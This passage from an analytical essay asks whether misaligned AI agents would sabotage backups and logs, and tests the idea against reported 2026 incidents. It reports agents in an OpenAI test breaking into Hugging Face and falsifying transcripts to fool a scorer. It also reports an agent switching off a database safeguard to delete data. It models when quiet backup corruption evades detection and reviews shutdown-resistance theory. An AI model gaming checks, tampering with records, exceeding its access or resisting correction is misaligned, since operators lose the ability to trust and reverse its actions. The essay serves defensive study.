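| Large data transfers, or private storage opened to the internet | Microsoft gives no times for Storm-0501 | Probably hours or days, depending on the amount of data |
| Locks removed or backup schedules switched off | Storm-0501 removed locks after it had begun deleting | Minutes or none |
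| Backups or snapshots disappearing | The destruction has begun | Enough only to save what is left |
| Many files changing at once | Canary files stopped the wiper at the large plant | None for backups already deleted |

The timeline is most precise for the smaller plant. On 18 December, the attackers began scanning a private mobile network that connected it to other energy sites. They scanned the plant's internal network on 21 December, a Sunday, and connected to three of its controllers on Christmas Day. On 29 December they returned at about 5:30 in the morning, roughly 90 minutes before attacking the controllers.

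Ransomware victims may have less time, because a ransomware crew has reason to finish before anyone notices it, whereas the Polish attackers seem to have prepared for a coordinated date. In Mandiant's 2025 data, 48% of ransomware intrusions were discovered within a week. The large plant may not have had a long warning either, because CERT Polska could not confirm that the same attackers caused both the suspicious activity in the spring and the destruction in December.

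Early signs are easy to explain away. Staff at the smaller plant first blamed the shutdown on contractors doing maintenance there, and it was investigated only because CERT Polska knew about the other attacks. Acting on a warning can also be disruptive. Mandiant describes defenders who disconnected their own login systems to stop an attack from spreading and caused an outage by doing so. Disconnecting only the backup system would usually be much less disruptive, since a business can run for a few days without making new backups.

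MITRE ATT&CK's *Behavioral Detection for T1490* (2025) lists patterns that should trigger an alert on Windows, Linux, virtual-machine hosts, network devices and cloud services. In the cloud pattern, someone disables backup policies or versioning and then deletes snapshots or storage. This sequence is more suspicious than either step alone, because administrators have good reasons to do each one, and alerting on each separately would produce many false alarms.

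MITRE also suggests adjusting the cloud alert to distinguish legitimate backup software from unknown tools. That should reduce false alarms, but an attacker who has stolen the backup software's credentials may look legitimate too. Microsoft suggests watching for any change in how the account that synchronises passwords behaves, since it normally signs in from one machine and performs the same few tasks. The same check should work for many backup accounts, but it would be less useful for an AI agent with a wide range of duties, because the agent's normal activity varies more.

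Some sabotage might not trigger a deletion alert. Veeam's *Cyber Extortion Trends* reports that attackers in 2025 also tampered with backup settings and schedules in ways that could go unnoticed until the victim tried to restore. Veeam gives no figure for how common this is. If a company keeps each backup for 14 days and an intruder removes one database from the nightly job, the job would still finish successfully every night. After two weeks, the last good copy of that database could expire under the company's own retention rules. The company could catch this by checking that each backup contains everything it should.

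## Deciding whether a misaligned agent would have the same reasons

Ransomware crews destroy backups so that victims will pay, and saboteurs do it to make the damage last. A misaligned AI agent might do it simply to stop anyone from using the backups to reverse changes it had made to further its aim.

The agent that disables security updates to maximise uptime is a useful example. Suppose it does this on 200 servers. An administrator who notices can restore last week's settings, after which the updates resume, the servers restart and uptime falls. The argument that the agent would interfere with the backups has five premises:

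1. The agent has an aim that outlasts the task.
2. It expects someone to notice what it has done.
3. A rollback would undo what it has gained.
4. It can reach the recovery systems.
5. Interfering with them would help it more than it would expose it.

If all five are true, the agent has a reason to interfere, even without a survival instinct or hostility toward its operators. It doesn't have this particular reason if any of the five is false.

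Rollback often can't undo what an agent has gained. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that reverting a local file does not retract a release, and that cancelling an agent's action does not remove data it has already copied. An agent that wanted to publish a document would gain nothing by deleting the backups once the document is out. Deleting backups could help an agent protect changes that work only while they stay in place, such as changes to settings, permissions, program code and database records.

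Operators can change the agent's permissions to control whether it can reach the recovery systems. They have much less control over its aims and expectations, which are also harder to check.

### From chess robots to off switches

The argument developed from an older one about switching machines off. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a 2008 conference talk, described a robot whose only goal was to play chess. If the robot were capable enough, it would try to prevent people from switching it off, because it could no longer play chess. It would also try to copy itself to other machines. Omohundro expected such systems to protect their goals from change as well, because a future version with a different goal might stop playing chess.

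In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) generalised this into the instrumental convergence thesis. Some intermediate goals are useful for a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. One example is self-preservation. Bostrom argues that an agent with a final goal that extends into the future can help to achieve that goal if the agent is still around. Another example is keeping its present final goals, since an agent that loses a goal will probably stop working towards it.

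Two kinds of rollback could threaten an agent's aim. Restoring the servers would undo the agent's work, while restoring an earlier version of the model might remove the aim itself. Bostrom's point about keeping goals applies to restoring the model. The agent would have a reason to prevent the servers from being restored if keeping its work would help it achieve its aim.

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) defines an agent as corrigible if it cooperates when people try to correct it. A corrigible agent lets its programmers alter it or turn it off, does not deceive them, and preserves their ability to correct it later. It also tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least to report them.

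They also proved that an agent will pay to avoid being shut down if shutting down earns it too little. Suppose an agent scores 100 if nobody presses its shutdown button, and there is a 50% chance that somebody will. By deceiving its programmers, it can cut that chance to 20%, but the effort lowers its score to 95. If shutting down scores 0, the agent expects 50 points from behaving honestly and 76 from deceiving them. If shutting down scores 90, it expects 95 from honesty and 94 from deception. It prefers deception whenever

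*score for shutting down < 95 − (0.5 × 5) ÷ 0.3*

which is about 87. Here 0.5 is the chance that nobody presses the button if the agent is honest, 5 is the cost of the deception, and 0.3 is how much the deception reduces the chance of a press.

If the score for shutting down is very high, the agent instead has a reason to get itself shut down, possibly by doing harm on purpose. Soares and colleagues therefore considered setting the score so that the agent is indifferent to whether its shutdown button is pressed.

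An indifferent agent would not sabotage the button, but it would have no reason to maintain it either. The same would be true of backups, which are useful only if someone needs to restore something. An agent that did not care whether a restore succeeded might let the backups lapse to save disk space. The requirement to repair safety measures, or report faults in them, is therefore especially relevant to recovery systems.

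*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identifies conditions under which an agent has a reason to leave its off switch alone. The robot's goal in the game is to do what is best for a human, but it may not know what that is. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the robot thinks there is a 70% chance that the action will benefit the human by 10 points and a 30% chance that it will harm them by 20. Acting immediately is worth 1 point on average. A human who knows which is true will stop the action only if it is harmful, so waiting for the human to decide is worth 7 points on average. If the robot is instead certain that the action is worth 10 points, it has nothing to learn by waiting, and even a small chance that the human will stop it by mistake gives it a reason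 to disable the switch. Sometimes that would be sensible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give the toddler an off switch.

The same reasoning applies to a restore. If the uptime agent were unsure whether its operators would accept weaker security in return for fewer restarts, it could learn from a restore that they would not. If it were certain that only uptime mattered, the restore would only be a setback.

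However, uncertainty is not always enough. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that when the human and the AI each see only part of the situation, the AI can have a reason to disable its switch even if the human is perfectly rational. If the AI sees everything the human sees, it has no incentive to defer. An agent that can read all the logs and alerts that its administrators read may be close to that position.

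A good goal does not necessarily remove the problem either. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) considers an agent that is certain of its goal and sees no value in people correcting it. For almost any goal, the possibility that people will overrule such an agent is a disadvantage to it. A goal of promoting human welfare would rule out killing people, but it might not rule out weakening their veto, since that need not hurt anyone. Corrupting backups would weaken the veto because operators would still have the authority to order a restore, but the restore would fail.

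### What the critics dispute

Clark concedes that this establishes an incentive but is not a prediction of what an agent will do. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow writes that a billion dollars would help him achieve many things, but he isn't trying to become a billionaire, because of the time it would take and the risk of failure. Similarly, an agent might benefit if the backups disappeared but still have good reason not to delete them.

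To test the convergence thesis, Gallow imagined a superintelligent agent with randomly chosen desires and worked out which choices it would tend to make. He found only three general tendencies, which were to favour choices that leave less to chance, preserve the agent's desires, or give it more choices later. He found no general tendency towards self-preservation or acquiring resources.

An agent tends to preserve its desires because doing so leaves it more outcomes to choose from. Suppose it can either keep its desires and later choose between A and B, or adopt new desires that will make it choose A. Keeping them allows two possible outcomes, and changing them allows one. If the agent values all three outcomes independently and at random, then about two times in three the best outcome will be one it can reach by keeping its desires.

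Deleting a backup would remove an option for an agent with these tendencies, because it might need the copy later, but keeping the backup would let other people reverse the agent's work. Gallow's results do not settle which of these matters more, so it isn't clear what such an agent would do.

Random desires are also an odd assumption for a trained agent, and Gallow accepts them mainly for the sake of argument. The assumption is a good way to test the claim that nearly every intelligent agent would seek the same things. It is less informative about an agent whose operators have given it an uptime target, because that agent's aim isn't random.

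*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that a rational agent need not tend to preserve its goals. If that is right, an agent may have no reason to stop its operators from restoring an earlier version of the model. It could still have a reason to stop them from restoring the servers, because that would undo its changes there without altering its goals.

Other critics have focused on theorems that try to prove that agents will seek power. In a simple example, shutting down leads to one final state, while staying on lets the agent choose among three others. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to these states, and shutting down earns the highest reward in only six of them. In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a much more general result of this kind and suggested that capable agents would therefore tend to avoid shutdown.

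Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that an agent acts on the rewards it actually has, however many other reward functions are possible. There are more ways to harm an old lady than to help her across the road, but that doesn't make a decent person likely to harm her. Thorstad also imagines replacing the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states in which the agent only counts sheep. If we counted possible reward functions, we would find that most favour entering that network and never leaving. If a sophisticated agent would treat all the sheep-counting states as much the same, the number of states is a poor guide to its behaviour.

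Thorstad mainly argues against a much larger claim, that many agents would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. An agent could delete a backup without any such ambition. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Thorstad remarks that his dog does not always obey him but would not eat him. Even if occasional disobedience does not lead to catastrophe, it can be enough for an agent to destroy a company's backups.

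Some of Thorstad's other points do apply to backups. Agents can have several goals, and one may restrain another. Thorstad would find more money useful but would not rob a bank, because he also values fairness and the law. An agent that cared about both uptime and its operators' wishes might leave the backups alone for a similar reason.

An agent also might not need separate training for every kind of backup. Thorstad argues that current models learn general features of situations, so a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. Likewise, a model that has learned not to destroy its users' files may avoid destroying copies of those files.

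Thorstad also points out that a request can change what an agent prefers. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. An agent might likewise prefer to keep running but stop when someone asks. This is less reassuring for backups, because an agent would have to destroy them before anyone asked for a restore, so the request may come too late to change what it does.

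Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, partly defends the convergence thesis. He argues that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but that we often cannot rank an agent's options by how much power they give unless we know its goals. The thesis therefore predicts little in many situations, but it predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. Something similar may be true on a smaller scale, since an agent that administers a company's whole network, including the backups, has far more opportunity to stop people from undoing its changes than one that can edit only a single folder.

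The critics give good reasons to doubt that agents in general will attack backups. Their arguments are much weaker against the narrower claim that an agent would have a reason to attack them if a restore threatened its aim and it could prevent the restore at little risk. Experiments are needed to find out how often trained agents meet those conditions.

### A model of the agent's choice

Interference can help an agent by making a restore fail, but it can also alert the operators. A simple model can compare the two effects. Let *p* be the chance that someone notices the agent's change, and *s* the chance that a restore then succeeds. The operators reverse the change only if both happen, so it survives with probability

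*1 − ps*

The numbers in the table are invented.

| What the agent does | Chance of being noticed (*p*) | Chance that a restore then succeeds (*s*) | Chance that the change survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the backups alone | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.73 |
| Destroys the backups | 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.81 |
| Destroys the backups it can reach, but an offline copy remains | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.24 |
| Quietly corrupts the backups | 0.35 | 0.3 | about 0.90 |

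Destroying the backups almost guarantees that someone will notice, but it makes a restore so unlikely that the agent's change is slightly safer. If the company also has an offline copy, the change has a 0.24 chance of surviving when the agent destroys the backups, compared with 0.73 when it does nothing.

The offline copy does not have to be very reliable to have this effect. If destroying the backups leads to discovery 95% of the time, the agent does better by destroying them only when the chance of a successful restore afterwards is below about 28%.

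An offline copy can deter only an agent that knows about it. An agent that didn't know would expect a survival chance of 0.81 and might destroy everything it could reach. The company could probably still recover, but only after an outage that it might have avoided by telling the agent about the copy. The company can tell the agent that the copy exists without giving it access or revealing where the copy is.

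The agent's reason to destroy backups also depends on how likely its original change is to be noticed. If someone would notice the change 90% of the time anyway, it has only a 19% chance of surviving when the agent leaves the backups alone, and destroying them raises that chance a lot. If someone would notice it only 10% of the time, it has a 91% chance of surviving with the backups left alone, and destroying them lowers that chance. With these numbers, destroying the backups helps the agent only when the chance of discovery is above about 21%.

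Better monitoring makes the agent's change easier to find, but it can therefore also give the agent more reason to destroy any backups within reach. If the agent knows there are good copies it can't reach, it loses most of that reason, and the monitoring is still useful.

Quiet corruption, such as dropping one database from the nightly backup, gives the agent its best result in the table. An offline copy may not help, because it could have been made from already incomplete data. Companies need ways to find such damage before an emergency, including test restores.

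So far, the model ignores what discovery costs the agent. Its operators might remove its access or replace it, even if they could not reverse the change. Let *c* be that cost, measured as a multiple of what the change is worth to the agent. The expected value of each option becomes

*1 − ps − cp*

Destroying the backups is now better than leaving them alone only if *c* is below about 0.12, roughly an eighth of the value of the change, whereas quietly corrupting them is better than leaving them alone until *c* reaches about 3.3. A modest penalty for discovery could therefore deter open destruction but do little to prevent quiet corruption, which barely raises the chance of discovery.

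The value of *s* also depends on what the agent does after a restore, not just on the condition of the backups. If the operators restored the servers but left the uptime agent running, it could disable the updates again. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents that keep memory and other data over long periods, describes a related problem. After a restore, an agent may generate a slightly different version of a request it has already made, and so send a payment twice or grant a permission that someone has revoked. Only 27 of the 435 works in the survey offered any way to roll back.

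Recovery can thus be unreliable even without sabotage. If *s* were only 0.2 to begin with, a change with a 30% chance of discovery would survive 94% of the time, so the agent would have little reason to tamper with the backups.

The results show that a modest change in the chance of discovery or recovery can change which option is best for the agent. They cannot be used to estimate how likely any agent is to attack backups, because the inputs are invented. The model also assumes that the agent can estimate those chances and acts on its estimates. A real agent might misjudge them, or rule out sabotage because its training has made it unwilling to deceive its operators.

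### Where the comparison with ransomware breaks down

A ransomware crew has to reveal itself to get paid, so *p* is 1 whatever it does to the backups. With the same values of *s*, the victim would fail to recover 10% of the time if the crew left the backups alone, 70% if it quietly corrupted them and 80% if it destroyed them. Destroying them is the best of these options for the crew because the crew doesn't need to stay hidden afterwards. It raises the chance that the victim can't restore, and so might pay, by 70 percentage points, whereas it raised the agent's chance of success by only 8 points.

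Ransomware cases are better evidence about which systems a misaligned agent might target than about how it would attack them. Backup servers, snapshots and administrator accounts matter to both kinds of attacker because they determine whether a restore will work. But an agent that doesn't have to reveal itself to demand a ransom has more reason to interfere quietly, and might do so gradually over many ordinary tasks.

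An agent may also want to keep some copies, whereas a ransomware crew would usually have no reason to preserve a victim's backups except to steal data from them or sell them back. A model's weights are the numbers it has learned in training, and anyone with a copy of them and suitable computers can run the model. Bostrom points out that for software that can duplicate itself, the survival of one particular instance may matter less than whether some future system continues to pursue the same goal. An agent with such an aim might protect a backup of its current weights, or make extra copies, while trying to destroy an earlier version that lacked the aim. Defenders should therefore look for unexpected copies of a model as well as missing ones.

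Some agents would have no motive to destroy backups. Gallow gives the example of a superintelligent agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Gathering resources or improving itself would only delay the delivery. The agent would also have no reason to protect its work from a restore the following week, because it would already have delivered the milk.

An agent told to install one update and stop has less reason to resist a later restore than one told to keep uptime as high as possible. But a task with a clear end does not guarantee that the agent has no reason to interfere with recovery, since training might give it aims that its operators never wrote down. Even an agent with no further aims could have a reason to interfere during the task. If its goal is to have a program pass its tests on Friday, a rollback on Thursday could undo its progress.

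The table compares a misaligned agent with four other threats to recovery systems. The rows for the extortionist and the saboteur follow the attacks described earlier. The spy's row is based on long-running espionage such as the BRICKSTORM intrusions, with some inference about backups. The rows for the two agents are inferences from each agent's aim or lack of one.

| Threat | Backups | Logs | When | How visibly |
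|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortionist | Deletes or encrypts them so that the victim can't restore | May encrypt or delete them, which also hides what was stolen | Usually just before encrypting the live systems | Quietly at first, then openly with a ransom demand |
| Saboteur | Destroys them or makes them harder to use, to prolong the damage | May destroy them deliberately or along with other data | During the main attack, sometimes on a planned date | Openly, because the damage is the purpose |
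| Spy | Usually leaves them intact, but may copy data from them | Removes traces, or waits for the logs to expire | Throughout a stay of months or longer | As little as possible |
| Misaligned agent | May corrupt them, let them lapse or destroy them if a restore threatens its aim; may preserve copies of itself | May alter or remove records of its changes | Before anyone tries to reverse the changes | Probably quietly, unless it expects discovery anyway |
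| Mistaken agent | Deletes or overwrites them by accident | Usually leaves them alone, but may delete them as clutter | At any point in a task | Often plainly, with no attempt to hide it |

After a deletion, it may be hard to tell a misaligned agent from a mistaken one. An intact log is weak evidence of an honest mistake, because a misaligned agent might leave the log alone to make the deletion look accidental. Investigators could also check which backups are missing. If the agent recently changed the system and the only missing backups are the ones that could reverse that change, the deletion is more suspicious. It may still be innocent, because routine clean-up jobs often delete the oldest backups first, and those are the most likely to predate the change.

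## Checking that reasoning against what AI agents have done

If the five premises are right, we should expect an agent to interfere with recovery systems when a restore or a record threatens its aim, and to leave them alone otherwise. We can roughly check this against three break-ins from 2026 in which AI models did some or all of the work. For each one, we look at what the models did to backups, version history and logs, and whose aim they were serving.

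### OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it intended each agent to work alone on its own task. Some of the agents left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In its technical report, OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation. An internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent, carried out most of the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI sells, also took part.

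Nobody had asked the agents to attack another company. OpenAI concluded that they were trying to cheat on the test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had solved. Some of those 198 may be impossible, but the agents rarely gave up. They found a way to message each other, and 93% of the tasks they discussed were among the 198.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages and about 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face believed that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Under either explanation,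 the agents were trying to get a passing score in a way that OpenAI had not intended.

Wijk and colleagues found from the agents' recorded reasoning that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined in because they thought it would help the others. This contradicts *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026), which suggested soon after the attack that the AI did not know it was hacking. Joining in was therefore misalignment even on Shah and colleagues' definition, which requires a system to know that it is causing harm.

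### What the agents reached at Hugging Face

The agents first got into the software that processes datasets for Hugging Face's website. According to OpenAI, they ran their own commands in 41 running copies of it and took full control of at least one of the machines it ran on. They then gained administrator-level access to a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines that share the work of running a company's software. They also collected credentials for Hugging Face's private network, cloud accounts, code repositories and staff messaging system.

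Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, according to its own summary, which appears in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The actions ran from 9 to 13 July. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) breaks them down by day and places 44% on Saturday 11 July. Most of the actions failed, but an agent loses very little when an attempt fails.

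The agents could change things as well as read them. They started their own programs in two connected clusters and published their own datasets on the public site. On 13 July they modified one of Hugging Face's private code repositories and opened a draft request to merge the change. Someone OpenAI does not identify then closed the request and deleted the branch holding the edits before any of them reached the main code.

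A code repository keeps earlier versions of a program, so it is also a recovery system. The agents downloaded four private repositories, including the full history of one, but OpenAI does not report that they destroyed any history. According to noze, Hugging Face confirmed that the agents had write access to its code and found no unauthorised changes or branches. This does not quite match OpenAI's account of a modified repository, perhaps because Hugging Face looked after the branch had gone.

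OpenAI does not mention backups in its report, and Hugging Face did not mention them in its first public statement, *Security incident disclosure* (2026). These omissions are weak evidence that the agents did not touch the backups. OpenAI also does not say whether an agent could have used the stolen credentials to delete the backups.

The most direct evidence about deletion comes from Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical timeline. He told Forlini that the agent sent every destructive cloud command as a dry run, which simulates an action without carrying it out. Carreira thought that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But a dry run also shows what a stolen credential can do, and an attacker who planned to delete something later might start with one. The safest conclusion is that the agents considered destructive actions, or at least tested whether they had permission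 for them, and had no use for the damage.

### The records the agents tried to alter

The agents treated the records of their own work very differently. Many looked for ways to change their transcripts because they believed the scorer would read them and disqualify any agent that had cheated.

Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts to work with. At least 20% of the agents expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and looser criteria gave estimates of around 50%. About 7% of the transcripts contained false entries. The false entries the researchers found were small tests, although they warn that they might have missed more sophisticated tampering. Agents also looked for ways to remove older entries but apparently had not succeeded by 13 July.

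OpenAI says that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the false entries in transcripts that OpenAI itself supplied, unless its statement is about different records. OpenAI and the outside researchers agree that the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, and that there was little sign they were trying to fool people.

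The agents expected someone to examine how they had got their answers, but no such check existed. They had already worked out how to produce the answers to their tasks, and Wijk and colleagues believe they could have submitted them and passed. Instead, the agents put a great deal of effort into defeating the check they expected, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of that effort. An agent's beliefs about monitoring can therefore matter as much as the monitoring itself, and expecting a check did not make these agents behave honestly.

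Some agents could also edit or delete log files in their own workspace. They correctly concluded that the authoritative record was somewhere else, but a few tampered with the files anyway in case it helped.

This complicates the idea that an out-of-reach copy will deter an agent from destroying the copies it can reach. Deterrence works only if the destruction is likely to be noticed. These agents probably saw no downside to deleting a few local files, so even a small chance of a benefit was reason enough to do it. An out-of-reach copy still protects the data, but a company should expect some agents to damage the local copies if they see no penalty for trying.

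### How Hugging Face investigated and rebuilt

Hugging Face first noticed the attack through software that uses a language model to sort security alerts. According to noze, several of its other defences had also raised alerts, but nothing connected them or increased their priority during the attack. The attack was busiest on a weekend. Hugging Face later announced improvements, including a system that contacts a responder about a serious alert within minutes on any day of the week.

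The investigators had Hugging Face's own logs. While working to stop the intrusion, they also found some of the agents' logs on an outside server that the agents had used as a base. By matching the two sets of logs, they could connect a command that an agent had sent with its effect on Hugging Face's systems.

The agents had encoded much of the material, so it was unreadable at first. A simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that investigators later recovered by decoding the traffic. A company can therefore keep every log it needs and still be unable to tell what an agent took, at least for a while.

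Hugging Face used language models to read more than 17,000 events. It first tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable over the internet, but their safeguards blocked much of the work because they could not distinguish a person investigating an attack from a person planning one. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. The analysis took hours, though Hugging Face says it would usually take days, and the stolen credentials in the logs never left the company's systems. Hugging Face advises other companies to choose and test such a model before they need it.

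Hugging Face closed the flaws the agents had used, removed their access and rebuilt the compromised machines. It revoked the credentials it knew the agents had touched and began replacing others as a precaution.

The company found no evidence of tampering with the models, datasets or applications on its public site, and found that the agents had read from an internal database but never written to it. It also compared the digest of each software package it had published with the expected value. A digest is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and it changes if anyone alters the file. All the digests matched, which is strong evidence that the packages were intact, provided that the agents could not also change the list of expected values.

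Most of these findings come from Hugging Face, the victim. Wijk and colleagues' investigation did not cover how far the agents had got into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's later report supports much of the account, but OpenAI isn't neutral either.

### Rebuilding the server but keeping the model

Before the attack on Hugging Face, agents took control of an internal OpenAI service and overloaded it until it stopped working on 4 July. OpenAI took the service offline, kept its storage as evidence and had a rebuilt version running on 6 July. By 8 July, agents were using the rebuilt version to exchange messages again.

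The research model was being trained while earlier agents were misusing the old service. OpenAI found that such behaviour had sometimes earned rewards in training, which made it more likely to happen again. Rebuilding the server removed the agents' files and accounts but did not change what the model had learned.

The agents had also left material in storage. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found it and used it to regain administrator access to the service. They read 956 secrets that day, including credentials for OpenAI's security-monitoring tool. OpenAI does not report any interference with the tool, and an alert from it led to the discovery of the incident.

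The same day's timeline shows that somebody deleted programs and storage volumes that the agents had created. This happened 26 minutes before OpenAI's responders began to stop the test, so the agents probably did it themselves. The last day of the Hugging Face attack also included a "cleanup" phase, which noze does not explain. An agent might delete what it created to hide it, or because tidying up is a normal end to a task, but investigators lose evidence in both cases.

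OpenAI then started a much wider rebuild of the cluster, its database and its storage. It also shut down the research model and moved its weights to restricted storage. Ordinary ransomware recovery has no equivalent to that last step, because what the victim restores does not include the attacker's skills.

### JADEPUFFER and the missing key

The agents in the OpenAI test had no reason to make Hugging Face lose its data, but an agent working for an extortionist would have one. On 1 July 2026, the security company Sysdig described what it considers the first ransomware attack that a language model ran from beginning to end. *JADEPUFFER* (Michael Clark, 2026), Sysdig's account of the attack, uses that name for whoever was behind it.

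The agent started on an exposed server that hosted a tool for building AI applications, then attacked a company's production database server. The database held 1,342 configuration items, which are settings that control how a company's programs run and find each other. The agent encrypted all of them and deleted the originals. It also deleted the table that held their history, so the company could no longer look up earlier versions in the same database. Finally, it left a ransom demand.

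The history table was the closest thing to a backup on the server, and deleting it fits the usual ransomware pattern. But the agent had generated a random encryption key, displayed it once, and neither stored it nor sent it anywhere. Clark concludes that the victim could not have recovered the settings even by paying. The agent could apparently read the results of its commands, so a copy of the key might survive in the operator's records. Sysdig could not see those records, and nothing suggests the operator knew to look for a key there.

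Without a key to sell, the extortionist gained very little by destroying the history. A victim who asked the criminals to decrypt a file as proof would soon discover that they had no key. The attack looked like ransomware but destroyed data as a wiper does. The model may have been reproducing the steps of a typical ransomware attack without keeping track of why criminals take them. If so, an agent might destroy recovery data because it has learned that this step comes next, without calculating the benefit.

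The agent went on to delete entire databases. In a code comment, it claimed it had already copied the data to another server, but Sysdig found no evidence of a copy. The database blocked one deletion because other data depended on what was being deleted. The agent worked out the reason, switched off the check and tried again. Storm-0501's attackers similarly removed Azure resource locks that were blocking their deletions.

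It is less clear what the agent did to backups stored separately. On the first server, it listed several storage areas, including one for backups, then looked for credentials in another. Clark does not report that it deleted the backups. Sysdig had planted text for the agent to read, so at least part of what it saw on that server may have been a decoy. The agent deleted some of its own temporary files, but Clark does not describe it deleting the servers' logs.

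### Was JADEPUFFER really autonomous?

Sysdig bases its claim that the agent acted autonomously mainly on the agent's speed and the notes in its code. The agent sent more than 600 distinct pieces of code, many with notes explaining why it had chosen a target. When it failed to log in with an account it had created, it found the fault and sent a working correction in 31 seconds. A person would probably have needed longer to read the error and rewrite the code.

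This is good evidence that a model wrote the commands and responded to errors, but weaker evidence about who planned the attack. Sysdig could not see the agent's instructions and does not know where the agent got the administrator's password for the database. A person may have supplied the password and picked the victim. The security company Expel has also questioned how autonomous the attack was.

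The payment address adds to the uncertainty. It is the same as an example used throughout Bitcoin's technical documentation, so the model may have recalled it from its training data. The address is also in real use, with 737 transactions in its history, so a ransom would have gone to a stranger if the model chose it. The operator may have supplied the address instead, in which case the match with the documentation is either coincidental or deliberate. Clark could not tell which of these happened.

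The doubts about how autonomously the agent acted hardly affect the question of whose aims it served. Someone set it to work and stood to gain from the extortion, however few instructions they gave, so in Shah and colleagues' terms this is misuse. The case is evidence that an agent can destroy recovery data when that suits its user, and the victim's loss is the same whether a person approved every step or none.

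A follow-up campaign, linked to the name ENCFORGE, targeted AI model files. A company that trains its own models would find these files costly to replace, and would need earlier versions to roll back a model that had begun to misbehave. Many companies would not think to include model files in an ordinary backup of documents and databases.

### The 3AM attack on UK schools

In September 2026, a criminal used 3AM ransomware to attack a group of schools in the UK. The attack encrypted 37 machines and compromised three networks, according to *37 Machines Encrypted in UK School AI-assisted Ransomware Attack* (Ofonagoro, 2026). *3AM Ransomware Used Human-AI Hybrid Tactics in UK School Estate* (Coker, 2026) reports that the attacker also stole financial data.

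The security company Bitdefender investigated the attack, and Baciu's *3AM Hits European Schools* describes it as part human and part AI. The evidence is mostly timing. When a command failed, the next attempt followed 40 to 101 seconds later, and a complete rewrite took no longer than a small correction. When the attacker moved on to a new task, the gap was several minutes. Baciu thinks a person chose the tasks and a model handled the retries.

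Another clue is that the attacker tried to communicate with Veeam's backup product through its web interface using a network port and a login method that do not match Veeam's documentation. Baciu considers this a typical mistake for a model writing a command from memory. The attacker also brought in a published script for use with Veeam.

Neither detail shows that the attacker deleted any backups. The web interface can be used for ordinary administration as well as sabotage, and ransomware crews often target Veeam for the credentials it stores. A call with the wrong port and login method would probably also have failed. But a model that retries every minute or so can correct such a mistake much faster than most organisations would notice it.

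Bitdefender had no access to the attacker's machine, so it does not know which model the attacker used or whether a person was copying commands and results back and forth by hand. Baciu infers the model's role from the commands it left behind. The aim is easier to identify. The attack ended in encryption and data theft, as ransomware attacks usually do, so whoever looked for the backup software was doing it for extortion.

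### Did any agent attack recovery for its own reasons?

JADEPUFFER is the clearest case of an AI agent destroying recovery data, but it was pursuing a criminal's aim. The OpenAI agents, the clearest case of misalignment, are not reported to have destroyed a backup. The five premises could explain both why there is no such report and why these agents targeted their transcripts.

| Premise | Hugging Face's backups | The agents' own transcripts |
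|---|---|---|
| The aim outlasts the task | Barely, because an agent needed only a passing score | Long enough, because scoring came after the work |
| The agent expects someone to notice | Unclear | Yes, it expected the scorer to look for cheating |
| A rollback would undo its gain | No, because restoring a server does not retrieve copied files | In effect yes, because the scorer could cancel a pass |
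| It can reach the recovery system | Not reported | Partly; it could falsify some entries but apparently not remove old ones |
| Interfering helps more than it exposes | No clear benefit | Many agents seem to have thought so |

Transcripts and disqualification let someone discover what an agent has done and take away what it has gained, although they are not the same as backups and restores. The agents tried to corrupt a system that they thought threatened their aim and, as far as anyone has reported, left alone one that did not. This is what the argument predicts, but it is only one incident, and the table applies the premises with the outcome already known.

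The incident therefore gives some support to the claim about logs. It gives much less support to the claim about backups, because nobody has reported a case in which a restore threatened a misaligned agent's aim and the agent could have prevented it. Some models have interfered with their own shutdown in laboratory experiments, which makes resistance to a restore more plausible but does not show how often it would happen in ordinary work. Accidents, such as an agent's deletion of data at the software company PocketOS, are not evidence of a motive.

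The lack of a reported case is only mildly reassuring. Investigators hear about attacks that somebody notices, and quiet interference with a backup might go unreported or be recorded as a configuration error. There have also been few opportunities for such interference, because few companies have so far given agents both a long-running goal and control over backups.

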